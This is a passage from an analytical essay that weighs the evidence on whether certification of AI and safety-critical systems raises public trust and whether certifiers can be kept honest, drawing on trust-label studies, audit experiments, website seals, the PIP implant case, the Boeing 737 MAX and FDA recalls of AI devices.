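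Interviews suggest that some people hesitate because they distrust whoever would issue the certificate. In *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), 16 people, including developers and users, discussed a label modelled on the EU's energy label. According to the Lamarr Institute's *AI Labels*, an article about the same study, half doubted that issuers would be objective and feared bribery or manipulation. Nobody could name a clear authority to issue the label. Similarly, *Enhancing Perceived Fairness of AI-Based Personnel Selection Procedures*, an experiment on AI-led job interviews with 180 people, found that applicants' view of the procedure's fairness depended heavily on whether they trusted the certification label.

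People can therefore use a certificate instead of judging the camera themselves only if they already have an opinion of the certifier. The certifier in a new scheme has to earn that opinion first. An accreditation body could vouch for the certifier, but a worker who hasn't heard of the certifier probably hasn't heard of the accreditation body either.

People also misread what certificates cover. Of the 12 people Scharowski and colleagues interviewed, 11 understood the label's "security" criterion roughly as the scheme defined it, but only 2 understood "fair user interaction" that way. Tausch and colleagues describe a 1999 study in which Houston and Taylor found that WebTrust, a seal for online shops, raised shoppers' expectations of the products, although it covered the shop's business and security practices, not the products themselves. A factory manager would make the same mistake by taking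 an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as evidence that a camera detects people well.

People give fairly sensible answers when researchers ask what they want a certificate to cover. Some of Scharowski and colleagues' interviewees said a measure of accuracy was missing and worried that a label without one could encourage "blind trust". One wanted to know whether the AI had been right 99% of the time or only 80%. For high-risk uses, Kahdan and colleagues' participants found a certificate for the application itself more trustworthy than one for the company's management system, but Europe's standards bodies finished their management-system standard first.

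*Certified AI System = Trustworthy?*, a 2026 study summarised by OwnYourAI, interviewed 15 experts and 15 lay users. Both groups wanted certification of high-risk systems to be mandatory and specific to the setting, with tests in real conditions, frequent checks and stronger government oversight. The experts also said that a test of a medical program should measure how well the doctor and the program perform together.

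The evidence is mixed on whether certificates have larger effects for high-stakes systems. Scharowski and colleagues found that they do in a Swiss survey, but de Almeida and colleagues found no difference in their sample of 846. One possible explanation for the Swiss result is that low-stakes systems started with high ratings and had less room to rise. Consistent with this, the biggest gain the researchers single out was in hiring, where willingness to use AI started at only 36 and rose to 64. A rejected job applicant has time to appeal, and neither study can show how people would respond to a certificate for a more immediate danger, such as a robot that could crush them.

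### What people say and what they do

Almost all these experiments measured opinions, but the premise is about reliance, which is a behaviour. Opinions can change without much change in behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 2,610 people took part. Labels warning that an AI was sycophantic, meaning that it tells users what they want to hear, lowered trust by between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations but had little effect on how far its advice swayed people. The result may not apply to certificates, which are meant to reassure people rather than alarm them. Still, if people can trust an adviser slightly less and follow its advice anyway, they could also trust a certified camera slightly more without relying on it more.

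In the experiment closest to a safety-critical task, which OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises, 644 participants used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before they started, participants with a certified system trusted it more than those with an uncertified one (3.53 against 3.19) and were less vigilant (3.67 against 3.87). After they had used it, the certificate no longer had a direct effect on either measure, and the system's actual reliability mattered most. A certified system that performed badly fell further short of participants' expectations than an uncertified one that did, which reduced their trust.

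The certificate did change one behaviour. Among people using the unreliable system, those who believed it was certified followed its correct advice more often. This is some of the best evidence for the premise, because it concerns what people did. But a radiologist also needs to reject the program's wrong marks, and the lower vigilance at the start is a reason to check whether she would.

Surveys also show reliance without trust. In a 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, covering about 48,000 people in 47 countries, 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it. Most of that use probably involves chatbots and similar tools, where a mistake is seldom fatal. Still, the gap between use and trust means that a trust rating is a poor substitute for a record of what people do. In the experiment by Tausch and colleagues, trust explained 24% of the variation in how much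 money people handed over.

These studies also mostly asked people who would never read a safety certificate. The camera's certificate is most likely to be read by the manager who buys it, an insurer or a works council member. If the manager installs the camera because of the certificate, twenty workers may end up relying on it without changing their minds about it. Certificates could therefore affect professional buyers much more than the public, and experiments on the public cannot measure that effect.

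### Does acceptance follow certificates or experience?

Opinion polls seem to show strong support for certification. In a 2023 survey of 17 countries by the University of Queensland and KPMG, three in four people said they would be more willing to trust AI if assurance mechanisms were in place. The University of Melbourne's 2025 study found that 70% thought AI regulation was necessary. In a 2023 German poll for TÜV-Verband, the association of TÜV testing companies, more than four in five people wanted legal requirements for AI.

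Few people refuse an extra safeguard when the question mentions no price or delay, and TÜV-Verband's members have a commercial interest in the answers because they sell the safeguard. People who want rules also don't necessarily wait for them before using AI, since a large share of people already use it regularly.

Driverless taxis are a better test, because passengers have to decide whether to get in. In an early 2025 survey by the motoring organisation AAA, 13% of US drivers said they would trust a self-driving vehicle enough to ride in it, and about six in ten were afraid to. But the market research firm J.D. Power reported in 2024 that 76% of people who had ridden in a driverless taxi were confident in the technology, compared with 20% of the general public.

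That gap exists partly because people who were never afraid are more likely to try a driverless taxi. Changes in opinion across a whole city are less affected by who chooses to ride. In 2023, GrowSF, a local political group, found that more San Francisco voters opposed driverless taxis than supported them. By July 2025, its poll found about two supporters for every opponent. In the meantime, the taxis had become common, and residents could see them braking for pedestrians every day.

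The law may also have contributed. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, then Waymo's main rival in the city, struck a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. Removing an operator that the state judged unsafe could have reassured people about Waymo, although nobody has separated this effect from that of familiarity. If it did, the reassurance came from a widely noticed public enforcement action rather than from a document that few residents would have read.

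The sixth premise therefore has fair support as a claim about first impressions. People often say they trust an unfamiliar system somewhat more when it has a label from a credible issuer. There is little evidence that the label changes their behavior, and once they have used the system, its performance seems to matter much more. The stronger claim, that people will rely on such systems *only* if they are certified, looks false as a prediction, because San Franciscans filled driverless taxis without first seeing a certificate. It is harder to dismiss for a train's brake controller or a ventilator. Dangerous failures of these systems are rare, and without one, a barely adequate system looks the same as a good one, so passengers and patients learn little from using them.

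### A field study that could settle the question

If an independent body certified a driverless taxi company's driving software, the company could cheaply test whether the certificate makes people more willing to ride. It could show a short notice about the certificate to a random half of the people who open its app, keep prices and waiting times the same for everyone, and compare the two groups' bookings. If 10% of people normally book and the notice raised this to 11%, about 15,000 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. A large operator could reach that number in a few days.

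This would measure the effect only on people who had already installed the app. To reach more doubtful people, the company could write to households in a city where it was about to launch, mention the certificate in a random half of the letters, and compare how many people in each group took a first ride within a year. Neither version would measure whether pedestrians tolerate the taxis, so researchers would also have to survey residents who never ride.

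In medicine, researchers could recruit several dozen hospitals about to introduce the same certified program for marking tumours. All the radiologists would receive the same training, but those in a randomly chosen half of the hospitals would also learn about the certificate and what it covered. Every month, both groups would read archived scans with known answers, including some that the program had marked wrongly. These readings would not affect any patient's treatment, and the certificate would be real, so nobody would have to lie about it.

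The researchers would record how often each radiologist followed the program's correct marks and how often they followed its wrong ones. If the certificate raised both by the same amount, it would have made the radiologists more willing to follow the program but no better at telling when it was right. The study should run for at least six months, because the effect on trust in the bacteria experiment disappeared once people had used the system. If the two groups differed in the first month but not in the sixth, the certificate would have increased reliance only at first, and the radiologists would by then be judging the program on its record.

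## When a certificate deserves to be relied on

A certificate can make people rely on a bad camera as easily as on a good one. The last premise of the argument for certification is that the system deserves this reliance, so a certificate helps only if dangerous systems usually fail to get one. Economists have explained why a certifier might pass dangerous systems anyway, and the record of pollution audits, website seals, breast implants and aircraft suggests that the worry is justified.

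### What a buyer can learn from a pass

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Suppose half the cameras on sale can guard a robot well and half can't. A good one is worth €10,000 to a factory and costs €7,000 to make, while a bad one is worth €2,000. A factory that can't tell them apart will pay about €6,000, the average of the two values. At that price the makers of good cameras lose money and leave the market, so factories can buy only bad ones.

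An honest certifier can solve this problem. Factories will pay €10,000 for a camera they know is good, so its maker could spend almost €3,000 on an examination and still make a profit.

How much a factory learns from a camera's certificate depends on how often the certifier rejects unsafe cameras. Suppose makers submit 1,000 models, of which 800 are safe enough to be a robot arm's only safeguard and 200 are not, and the certifier passes 95% of the safe ones. Suppose also that one factory in ten would replace its light curtain with an uncertified camera, and three in ten would replace it with a certified one.

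| Certifier | Safe models passed | Unsafe models passed | Chance that a certified model is unsafe | Factories per 1,000 that rely on an unsafe camera alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 20% (any model) | 20 |
| Strict: fails 90% of unsafe models | 760 | 20 | 2.6% | 8 |
| Lenient: fails 10% of unsafe models | 760 | 180 | 19.1% | 57 |

With the strict certifier, fewer than half as many factories end up in danger, even though three times as many rely on the camera. With the lenient one, the number in danger nearly triples. About four in five of the lenient certifier's passes are correct, but a buyer who assumed every camera was safe would be right just as often.

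The result also depends on who applies. If every maker of an unsafe camera applies for a certificate, but half the makers of safe ones rely on their reputation instead, the certifier tests all 200 unsafe models but only 400 of the 800 safe ones. Economists call this adverse selection. If the certifier fails 40% of the unsafe models and 5% of the safe ones, it passes 120 unsafe models and 380 safe ones. Then 24% of certified models are unsafe, compared with 16% of uncertified ones, and a factory would do better to avoid certified cameras.

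### Why a certifier might be lenient

The maker usually chooses and pays the certifier, so a strict certifier can lose customers long before a lenient one loses its reputation. Even so, people generally assume that certifiers have a commercial reason to be accurate, as *Intermediaries Revisited* (Barnett, 2011) observes. On that assumption, a careless body's certificates should soon be worthless.

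In *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (2005), Strausz works out when reputation is enough to keep a certifier honest. A certifier that accepts money to pass a bad product gains once and risks its future fees, so it will refuse only if those fees are large. Honest certification therefore needs high fees, and Strausz finds that it tends towards monopoly. If certifiers compete by cutting their fees, each has less to lose by cheating.

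A monopoly has a different drawback, which is that buyers can learn very little even if the certifier never lies or takes bribes. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that, under certain conditions, a certifier without competitors profits most by revealing only whether a product exceeds some minimum quality. A maker whose camera barely passes will pay more for a plain pass than for a certificate that states the camera's mediocre miss rate. Competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything they know, but it may also reduce the profits that make honesty worthwhile.

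Letting makers choose the test doesn't help. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) finds that when they do, simple pass-or-fail certificates are likely to dominate, and that a planner acting for society could improve matters by raising the standard. These findings come from mathematical models, which don't measure how often real certifiers are lenient.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

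The best measurement comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories must hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

The existing system's rules included sensible safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could disqualify those that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

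Duflo and colleagues took 473 factories and randomly assigned about half to a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning the factory.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings agreed best with these back-checks earned more (52,500 rupees against 35,000 for the least accurate quarter).

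Near the end, the engineers also back-checked factories under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for particulates in the air, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Most of the auditors' figures were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

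Under the new system, that share fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Emissions also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, because the regulator was willing to act on honest reports. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of factories within the limits hardly changed.

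The experiment cannot separate the effects of the four changes. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but Duflo and colleagues did not randomise its timing. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

Anyone can repeat a smoke measurement and compare it with a legal limit, but the law sets no permitted miss rate for the factory's camera. Two honest auditors could therefore disagree about it.

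### Seals on websites

In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) compared the membership list of TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer of privacy seals, with data from SiteAdvisor, whose software visited websites automatically. The software gave each site a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the site's downloads to look for spyware.

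Of 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) proved untrustworthy, more than twice the 2.5% rate among about 528,000 sites without one. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for popularity and compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms. A user who treated the seal as a sign of safety would therefore have been more likely to choose an untrustworthy site.

This result needs qualifying because Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board and because TRUSTe's rules concerned privacy policies. A site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking those rules, so some of these sites may have met every requirement. TRUSTe (2006) replied to an earlier version that 12% of applicants failed to earn its seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. That reply doesn't answer the finding, because a certifier can reject 12% of applicants and still pass most of the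 bad ones. Edelman also reports that TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had required no changes as a result.

BBBOnLine, a stricter competitor that examined applicants in more detail, did better. Only 3 of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, although the numbers are too small to rule out luck. It had few members and a backlog of applicants, and it eventually closed its privacy seal to new members. Buyers of certificates apparently preferred the easier seal, as the theory of lenient certifiers would predict.

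### PIP and TÜV Rheinland

A French manufacturer, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), filled breast implants with industrial silicone that did not meet the required quality. It had hired TÜV Rheinland, a German company separate from TÜV AUSTRIA, as its notified body. French authorities discovered the silicone in 2010.

The facts appear in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017). TÜV Rheinland, which assessed PIP's quality system, visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It never inspected the business records or ordered an inspection of the implants themselves. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP had used the wrong silicone.

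The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the law then in force did not generally require a notified body to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records. But the body had to be alert, and if evidence suggested that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its duties. The Court also held that the purpose of a notified body's work was to protect patients, but left each country to decide when patients could claim compensation from the body.

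National courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. The National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that a court in Toulon found it liable to French patients in 2013, whether or not PIP had deceived it, while German courts had rejected such claims. Germany's highest civil court dismissed Schmitt's own claim in June 2017.

A duty to act on evidence achieves little if nobody is required to look for it. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices now requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test a sample of products. A similar fraud with the factory's camera would be to submit one network for examination and install a cheaper one in production. Somebody would have to send an inspector to detect this, but the inspector could do it in minutes by comparing a checksum of the installed weights with the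 one on the certificate.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

PIP hid its fraud from an outside certifier, whereas some of the people who checked Boeing's aircraft for the government were Boeing's own employees. Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard. Both had a system called MCAS, which was ordinary software rather than a learned function, and which could automatically push the nose down based on the reading of a single sensor. In both crashes, that sensor gave a wrong reading.

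The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in March 2017. Under a programme that Congress mandated, the agency delegates part of this work to authorised representatives, who work for the manufacturer but act on the FAA's behalf. Delegation makes practical sense because a manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft better than any outsider. But the representatives' salaries and careers depend on the company they check.

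The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic majority's staff, reports that in 2013 a representative agreed with Boeing's plan to present MCAS as part of an existing function, which would avoid closer scrutiny and extra pilot training. In 2016 a representative raised concerns within Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated activation of MCAS, both of which contributed to the crashes, but did not tell the FAA. In a Boeing simulator test, one of the company's own pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and found the result "catastrophic", while federal guidelines assumed a response within four seconds. Boeing did not share the test with the FAA and was not required to.

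In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much certification to industry. Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, agreed, but told reporters that the aircraft "was compliant and not safe", according to Good Morning America. If he was right, even an honest examiner who checked only compliance could have passed it. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more information about safety-critical systems and gave the FAA a say in who may represent it.

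Certifiers will be more tempted to delegate work on learned functions, because the developers hold the data and most of the expertise. A camera maker's own engineers could reasonably run the 3,000 test approaches, but someone outside the company should still draw the sample and see every result, including the failures.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

Few learned functions have both official approval and a public record of later failures. The largest group with both is probably the medical devices that the FDA has authorised.

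An authorisation is a public authority's permission to sell a product, which a certificate alone does not give. In the United States the FDA grants it, and the maker cannot choose a more lenient authority. A European notified body's certificate comes close to an authorisation because the maker cannot sell without it, although the maker chooses the body that issues it. Most AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, which compares them with a device already on sale and does not require a trial that follows patients forward in time.

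*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 authorised AI devices to the FDA's recall records up to November 2024. Sixty of them (6.3%) had been recalled, 182 times in total. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

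Devices without any reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for company type, clearance period and medical specialty. This comparison is better evidence than the statement by the study's lead author to MedTech Dive that the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not undergone clinical trials. That statement alone proves little, because many devices that stayed on the market had no trials either. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

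A later study found a weaker link. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices, 43 (4.8%) of which were recalled. Devices with missing information on clinical studies had a recall rate 1.39 times as high as those with published studies, but the plausible range ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference. The two studies cover many of the same devices, so they should not be counted as independent evidence.

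Neither study shows that authorisation makes devices safer, because both included only authorised devices. Recall rates are also a poor measure of harm, because a recall may concern a minor fault and happens only after somebody notices a problem. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices that Lee and colleagues studied but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors push these companies to launch too early, but the companies may also sell to more hospitals and have better systems for finding faults.

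It seems that approval of a machine-learning device gives limited assurance when nobody has tested the device on patients, and that problems often surface early. Lee and colleagues propose either trials before sale or a temporary clearance that lapses unless the maker supplies confirming data. The temporary clearance would suit the tumour program well, since a hospital can compare the program's marks with later diagnoses, but it would be less suitable for a ventilator controller because patients would bear the risk while the maker collected the data.

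### Making certifiers harder to capture

The last premise therefore holds only under certain conditions. A certificate deserves reliance if the certifier tested something relevant to safety, is worse off if it passes a dangerous product, and expects others to find out when it does. Market reputation alone seems too weak to ensure this.

Random assignment and central payment address the certifier's fear of losing a customer. European manufacturers now choose their own notified body and pay it directly. Instead, they could pay a fixed fee into a public fund and have an authority assign a body at random from those qualified for that kind of product. Manufacturers could reasonably object that few bodies understand both machinery and image processing, and that a random choice might send them to the slowest. But even with only three qualified bodies, a manufacturer could no longer threaten to take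 its business elsewhere. A fixed fee would also prevent the price-cutting that worries Strausz. These measures have the strongest evidence available, although it comes from one experiment that combined them with other measures.

Back-checks would be fairly cheap because they need to cover only a sample. If a second laboratory retested a random fifth of certified cameras, it would have an 89% chance of retesting at least one of ten bad cameras that a certifier had passed. An authority could also run routine planted tests, submitting a camera it had deliberately made worse. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical argument for this kind of test, and regard back-checks as a good substitute where the quantity being measured already varies on its own, as pollution does. Planted tests would show whether reliance on the certificate is warranted, and they would be particularly easy with a learned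 function, since the authority would only have to change the weights.

Liability would make a certifier pay for carelessness. Edelman suggests that certifiers who fall short of a reasonable standard of care might be liable for negligence. That seems better than liability for every wrong pass, because a valid test at the 5% level will sometimes pass a bad camera by chance. Negligence liability would still raise the price of certificates, and certifiers might respond by refusing difficult products or narrowing what they attest to. The PIP litigation shows how slow and unpredictable such claims can be. Schmitt received her implants in 2008, and the EU's highest court did not settle what a notified body owed her until 2017. The litigation offers little evidence that liability deters carelessness.

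Publishing results would help buyers judge certifiers, provided failures are published too. Otherwise a maker could try three certifiers and mention only the one that passed its camera. Makers could be required to enter each examination in a public register before it starts, as drug companies must with many clinical trials. Requiring certificates to state the measured miss rate would also counter the tendency, described by Lizzeri, to reveal only that a product passed. There is less evidence that publishing results works, though. TRUSTe published reports on its handling of complaints, but this evidently didn't make it stricter, because it judged the complaints itself.

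### Liability, insurance and public safety data

Liability could also reduce the need for certificates, because a manufacturer that must compensate injured people has a reason to be careful and knows its own product better than any certifier. But liability can't replace an examination before sale. Injured people are compensated only after the harm, and only if the manufacturer can pay. PIP became insolvent, which is partly why patients sought compensation from its certifier. A company with one product and little capital can lose no more than its assets, so the threat of a larger claim gives it no further reason to be careful.

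Unlike many certifiers, an insurer has its own money at stake. The Hartford Steam Boiler company began insuring boilers in the United States in 1866 and also inspected them, since it would have to pay if one exploded. An insurer could do the same with robots. If injuries at a camera-guarded robot cost €500,000 on average and happened once in 1,000 years of operation, the fair premium would be €500 a year. With a camera that allowed ten times as many injuries, the premium would be €5,000, so the factory would have a good reason to buy the better camera.

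To set those premiums, the insurer has to know which camera is worse. It would need either several years of claims from thousands of robots or the kind of performance test a certifier runs. Insurance therefore complements certification for new systems, and may partly replace it once enough claims have accumulated. Insurance also covers only losses that the law makes someone pay for, so an insurer has little financial reason to prevent pedestrian deaths if the compensation for them is low.

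Public safety data can best replace certificates where a system is heavily used and its failures are frequent and visible. Driverless taxis come closest to meeting these conditions, since their operators report crashes and distance driven. Such data come too late to protect the first passengers, and they are of little use for a train's brake controller, because its dangerous failures are rare.

Safety reports can still give an early warning. Ren, Fraser and Caiani found that devices flagged by a tool for monitoring these reports were about four times as likely to be recalled, although the estimate is very uncertain (1.01 to 13.10). Authorities could use the same kind of data to check certifiers, by listing incidents involving certified products under the certifier's name, alongside the number of those products in use. A certifier that kept passing bad products would then risk losing its customers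 and accreditation. Reputation can keep certifiers honest only if buyers and regulators can see such a record.
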